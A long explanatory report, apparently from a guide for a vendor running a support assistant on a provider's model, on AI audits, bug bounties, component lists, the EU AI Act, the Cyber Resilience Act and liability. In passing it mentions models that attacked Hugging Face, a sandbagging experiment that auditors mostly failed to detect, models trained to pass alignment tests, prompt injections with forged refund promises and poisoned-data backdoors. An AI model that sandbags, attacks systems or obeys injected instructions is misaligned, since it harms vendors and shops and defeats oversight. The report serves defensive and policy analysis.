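Auditors who are allowed to interview staff also need staff who feel able to answer. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 raised doubts about whether staff would feel able to.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its models came to attack Hugging Face in July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and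 asked the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an earlier statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), it said they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". At that point, OpenAI hadn't said publicly what the information was.

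Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI's general point is fair, because providers will admit auditors only if confidential material stays where they agreed it would. But if employees think an unguarded answer to an auditor could get them fired, they will say less, and the auditor may not notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends agreeing in advance on what auditors may examine and how they may use it. At the highest levels of assurance, it also recommends protected channels for employees to report concealment. A vendor reading a future audit of OpenAI should check whether the auditor could interview staff without a manager present.

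### Bug bounties and independent testers

Researchers can still report flaws without an invitation. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid report. Bounties suit flaws that a programmer can reproduce and fix, but many model flaws aren't like that. When OpenAI started its bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying they aren't separate bugs with a direct fix. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects. Neither program would have paid for a forged refund promise that fooled one shop's assistant.

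Independent testers also take legal risks. Attacking a model through the API may break the provider's terms of use, and the provider can close the tester's account or sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer crime charges for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't restrict what providers can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith testers who follow accepted practice. These protections would have to be narrow enough not to excuse a careless tester who harms someone.

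The vendor can run a small bounty for its own product. It could set up a fake shop with fake orders and pay $500 to anyone who gets the assistant to refund a stranger's order. It should first get the provider's written permission, because the hostile emails will reach the provider through the vendor's own API account. If the provider's filters treat those emails as misuse, the provider could suspend the account, and the real shops would lose their assistant.

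### Old findings and an unexamined product

An audit covers only what happened before its cutoff date. Anthropic's August risk report covers events up to July 15, and the newsletter writer thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. A vendor that consults the report in December is relying on information that is nearly five months old and predates the release of Claude Fable 5.2.

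*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit finding come with conditions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would review a provider's management once or twice a year, check each major release, and monitor the API's behaviour continuously. Until providers accept such a system, a vendor building on the model can compare the model's replies over time. If the comparisons show a change, the vendor should stop relying on the old audit until the provider explains it.

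Better access also can't make up for poor tools. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiment, auditors with access to activations still classified only one model in five correctly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is much to verify. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider can confirm or refute, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. If several auditors use the same tests, they can all miss the same fault, so three favourable reports may provide little more evidence than one. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that more people can argue about what it means.

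Even a perfect audit of the provider would not cover the support assistant built on its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* deliberately excludes companies that build on other companies' models, and gives examples of why a verdict on the model doesn't apply to the product. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it can call tools, and a worrying model can be fairly safe behind strong controls.

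The vendor can hire an auditor for its own part of the product and give them full access to the refund code, system prompt, document store and logs. According to the paper, an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That is true of the assistant's judgement about whether a kettle arrived broken, but it is too strict for the $2,000 daily cap, which an auditor can check by reading the code and sending it requests it should reject.

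## What providers must disclose to vendors, and who is liable

Audits and system cards are mostly voluntary, so a vendor has a firmer claim to information that the law or its contract requires the provider to disclose. The law and the contract also determine who pays if the support assistant harms someone.

### Lists of components

When Log4Shell became public in 2021, many companies had to search their own products for Log4j before they could patch it. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and the components inside those, can make that search unnecessary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from 13 other countries updated the recommended contents in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) recommends listing each component's name, version, producer and hash, and an identifier that software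 can look up.

When someone reports a software flaw, it usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The buyer's tools compare the catalogue with each product's list of components. If the flawed component is on a product's list, the buyer knows to check that product. If the list is complete and the component isn't there, the flaw doesn't affect the product. Whoever writes the list should state whether a missing entry is unknown or withheld.

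In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a similar scheme for AI systems. Besides ordinary software, a list can include the model, its version and producer, the models it was derived from, its training methods and datasets, and security controls such as input filters. The support assistant's vendor could fill in the model's name, version and producer, but would know little about the datasets. It would also have to mark the model file's hash as unknown, which the scheme recommends for anyone who doesn't have the file.

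Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, note that many of the largest commercial models come from companies that treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the entries for these will often be missing for the models that most vendors use. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the entries and record each gap as a known unknown. They also doubt that the G7 scheme can serve as a minimum standard, because it is voluntary and some of its fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

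### Why there is no catalogue of flawed weights

There would be few vulnerability records to check even a complete list against. A typical CVE entry names a component, the versions that have a flaw and the version that fixes it. The support assistant's tendency to accept forged refund promises doesn't fit that form, because one version of the model might accept 40% of them and the next 15%, and there may never be a version that accepts none.

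NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's weights should almost never get a CVE number. Every model is open to hostile inputs, so an entry for one model would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA would instead assign the number to the application that exposed the model without proper controls. It makes one exception, for backdoors planted through poisoned training data, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and stop using.

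NVIDIA publishes models itself, so this rule is in its interest. NVIDIA is right that an entry saying "can be jailbroken" would be useless if it applied to every model. But models differ widely in how often the same trick works on them, and a vendor choosing between two models would want to know if one fails 5% of the time and the other 40%. For models, published failure rates for each version would be more useful than a list of flaws.

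OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour. The company also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, where its closed models run. Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, but as a flaw in the Copilot product.

The catalogues that do cover AI are small. CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, lists 32 vulnerabilities under the general category for prompt injection. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in AVID, an open database of AI flaws, all from 2022 and 2023. *TAIBOM* (2025) notes that the two main formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a product's components, can connect a known flaw to a piece of software, but not to the training process or the model's outputs. If someone found a bug in a library that providers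 use for training, a vendor couldn't tell from an SBOM whether the model it uses was affected.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the cases they analysed, and jailbreaking in 27%.

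### What the EU AI Act entitles a vendor to

The EU's AI Act gives vendors a legal right to some information. Article 53(1)(b) requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep documentation for those who intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must also contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which the table covers in order.

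| Annex XII item | Use in securing the support assistant |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into | Some: it may show whether the provider expects the model to handle payments |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Some: the vendor learns which tests need permission |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | Little |
| 1(d) How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Useful for designing checks on tool requests |
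| 1(e) Versions of related software | Useful: the vendor can look these up in the CVE catalogue |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | Almost none |
| 1(g) Types and formats of input and output | Useful: if the model reads images, a photo of a kettle can carry hidden instructions |
| 1(h) Licence | None |
| 2(a) Technical means needed to integrate the model | Some: correct set-up avoids mistakes |
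| 2(b) Types, formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Some: the vendor can reject oversized emails |
| 2(c) Type, origin and curation of the data for training, testing and validation | Some: it may reveal careless screening, but can't rule out poisoning |

The annex doesn't require the provider to disclose most of what the vendor needs, such as how often prompt injections succeed, what the provider's filters block, which weaknesses other customers have reported and when the model's serving software changes. The vendor can argue that vulnerability to prompt injection is one of the "limitations" the provider has to explain. The provider can reply that the Act protects its trade secrets. Article 53 doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

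Asking the provider still takes little effort. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Companies that sign its transparency chapter commit to answering vendors' requests for necessary further information, normally within 14 days. The vendor could ask how often the model follows instructions hidden in retrieved documents, and which version of the model the provider tested. If the provider refuses to answer, the Act lets the vendor complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

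Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply with this duty for models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025. That includes GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, but a vendor with a tuned version will lose the model in January 2027, before the duty applies to it.

Developers don't owe vendors this documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. They lose this exemption if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A vendor may therefore be entitled to more information about a very large open-weight model than about a small one. Developers must publish a summary of the training content for both.

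The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. But the Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical talks with the provider. Those talks focus on the risks of the most advanced models, so the Commission is unlikely to prioritize a missing answer about refund emails.

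The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's text of July 27, which marks amended passages, shows no change to Article 53. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the main duties for general-purpose models as generally unchanged.

### Whether a model behind an API is a component

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and most of the rest applies from December 11, 2027.

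Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the support assistant depends on how the vendor delivers it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app a customer installs is in scope, while remote software that customers reach only through a browser is not, unless it supports an installed product. The Act therefore doesn't apply to the assistant if shops use it only through the vendor's website, but if they install a plug-in for their shop software, the plug-in is a product and the vendor is its manufacturer. CMS's *AI in every product* warns that any business that integrates a model, even through an API, and sells the product under its own name is a manufacturer, but this is true only for products within the Act's scope.

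The vendor's own server software counts as part of the product, but the provider's model doesn't. In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission distinguished software that a manufacturer designs, or has built to its own specifications, from a finished online service that it licenses. Under the draft, a manufacturer should treat the licensed service much like a component from another company. A model behind an API is a licensed service of this kind. A fine-tuned variant probably is too, because the draft groups slightly modified versions of a supplier's standard service with the standard service itself. The Commission adopted the final guidance in July. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* applies it in the same way to another company's cloud storage.

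Under the draft, the vendor has to assess the risks of relying on the service, check the supplier's security and put controls in the product itself, such as the support assistant's refund cap. It can't leave these duties to the provider. The vendor can use the supplier's security certificates as evidence, but a certificate for well-run servers doesn't show how the model responds to a forged promise. The draft also encourages manufacturers to have suppliers tell them about changes, and suggests putting security guarantees in the contract. A major change to the provider's service doesn't legally make the vendor's product a new one, but the vendor may have to revise its risk assessment.

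Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the manufacturer also has to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will have lasted about 16 months. A plug-in sold with five years of support could outlast three models with that lifespan, and the vendor would have to test and document each replacement.

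When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If the flaw comes from another company's component, the manufacturer has to report it only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. It must still deal with the flaw, and it must tell the component's maker unless it can confirm that the maker already knows.

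These rules would work well for a bug in the library that unpacks attachments, but they are harder to apply to a prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a hidden instruction that obtains a refund could qualify even though the model's weakness has no CVE number. The vendor should decide in advance which incidents it will report, because it won't have time to do so within 24 hours.

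### The Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act sets rules that manufacturers must follow to prevent harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines when they must compensate people for it. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state implements it in its own law.

The directive treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show negligence. They can claim from the maker of the product, and from the maker of a defective component if the product's maker agreed to its inclusion and it made the product defective. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share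 from the other.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A shop that loses money to false refunds can't claim. But if the assistant tells a customer that a kettle with a damaged cord is safe, and the customer gets an electric shock, the customer could claim from the vendor as the maker of the assistant. The customer could also claim from the provider if the model was a defective component. The kettle's maker might be liable as well.

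The provider would have a defence if the defect came from the vendor's product design or instructions. It could argue that a general-purpose model was not meant to give electrical advice, or that the vendor's system prompt told the assistant to keep customers from returning goods. The vendor could reply that the same model gives the same answer without any system prompt. The vendor should test and record this at once, before the provider retires the model.

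The directive also makes it easier for an injured customer to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that the defect or link is likely. If the customer sues only the vendor, the vendor may have to defend a model whose internal records it doesn't have.

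Neither the provider nor the vendor can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but a contract can affect how they divide the compensation between themselves. A vendor that uses an open-weight model may have to pay all of it, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product remains liable for the defects it causes.

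### The United States

No US federal law gives every vendor a right to the kind of information listed in Annex XII. CISA's recommendations create no new requirements, so vendors mostly depend on contracts. The government uses its power as a buyer. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask sellers of language models for acceptable use policies and for model, system or data cards. The next month, it dropped a general requirement for software suppliers to attest to secure development, and agencies now decide what evidence they need.

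Private standards can be stricter. Friedman and Leiserson cite the payment card industry's security standard, which requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and its outside components. They would extend such rules to data and models, so that a company selling an AI product would at least have to know what is in it and be able to answer questions. They acknowledge that buyers would have to take the seller's word that the records exist. A vendor that builds on a closed model would have to answer many questions by saying that the provider won't disclose the information.

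Regulators act mainly after the fact. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 its staff warned businesses that they couldn't avoid responsibility for an AI product by blaming the outside developer or by saying the technology was a black box they didn't know how to test. A vendor that advertises its assistant as "secure against prompt injection" therefore takes a legal risk, whatever its provider has promised.

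State law governs most injury claims, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead, including a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge. US courts generally hold a component maker liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. Selling ordinary API access may not meet the second test.

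### What providers' contracts offer

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard commercial terms protected customers mainly against copyright and similar claims. If someone sued a vendor claiming that the model's output infringed their rights, the provider would defend the case and pay, subject to exceptions. Neither company promised that outputs would be accurate, and both left customers to judge whether an output suited their purpose. The terms offered no comparable cover for losses caused by prompt injection.

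Both also generally limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the support assistant handles 1,000 emails a day at 1.7 cents each, the vendor pays its provider about $6,200 a year. An attacker who reached the $2,000 daily refund cap each day would take more than that in four days.

The terms also restricted testing. Both companies banned reverse engineering and limited attempts to get around their safeguards, although Anthropic's policy allowed for prior authorisation. The providers' retirement notices cover the end of a model but not every new filter or server update.

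A small vendor usually has to accept these terms. A large one can try to negotiate, and some requests would cost a provider little:

- Notice of changes to filters and serving software, not just to model names
- A warning when another customer reports a weakness that affects tool use
- Written permission to attack the vendor's own product
- A promise to keep the model version and internal records for a set period after the vendor reports an incident

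Evidence would help the vendor more than a slightly higher limit on damages, because without evidence the vendor may be unable to show that the provider owes it anything.

### Who should bear the loss

Economists who study accident law often favour placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For flaws in a closed model, that seems to be the provider, since nobody else can inspect the weights, search the training data or retrain the model. Suppose forged promises cost 5,000 vendors $1,000 each per year, and the provider could prevent most of those losses by spending $1 million on better training. The losses total $5 million a year, so the training is worth the money, but no single vendor would pay $1 million to avoid losing $1,000 a year. The provider also has less reason to pay if it isn't liable for the losses.

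The objection to making the provider liable is that the vendor chooses what the model may do. The provider sells the same model to vendors who use it to summarise meeting notes and vendors who let it move money. It doesn't know that the support assistant can issue refunds without a login, and it can't add the few lines of code that would stop a $400 payment. If the provider had to cover every such loss, careless vendors would have less reason to limit their products. The provider might also raise prices for everyone or forbid customers to connect the model to payments.

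The opacity of models also weakens the case for full provider liability. The provider can inspect and retrain the model, but it can't find every backdoor or be sure that a repair worked. Making it liable for flaws that nobody can find would give it a reason to fund research, add filters and warn its customers, but wouldn't make those flaws easier to find.

A business that deploys a chatbot can be held liable to its customers for what the chatbot tells them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Holding the deploying business liable protects customers, who can't be expected to know which company trained the model, but it leaves open how the business and its provider should divide the cost.

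The best division of liability depends on what went wrong. If the assistant pays out $400 because the vendor never set a cap, the vendor should bear the loss, even if the model was easy to fool. If an employee of the provider planted a backdoor, the provider should bear any losses that the vendor's reasonable limits failed to prevent. A provider that knew about the forged-promise weakness and didn't disclose it should also pay a share, because a warning would have let the vendor check claimed promises against its records.

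The vendor often can't tell these cases apart because the provider holds the evidence. Contracts could copy the directive's rule on disclosure. The provider would then bear the loss if the vendor shows that its own code and permissions worked as designed and the provider won't let an independent expert examine its records. To avoid this, the provider could show the relevant records to an expert under a confidentiality agreement, and it wouldn't have to give the vendor its weights.
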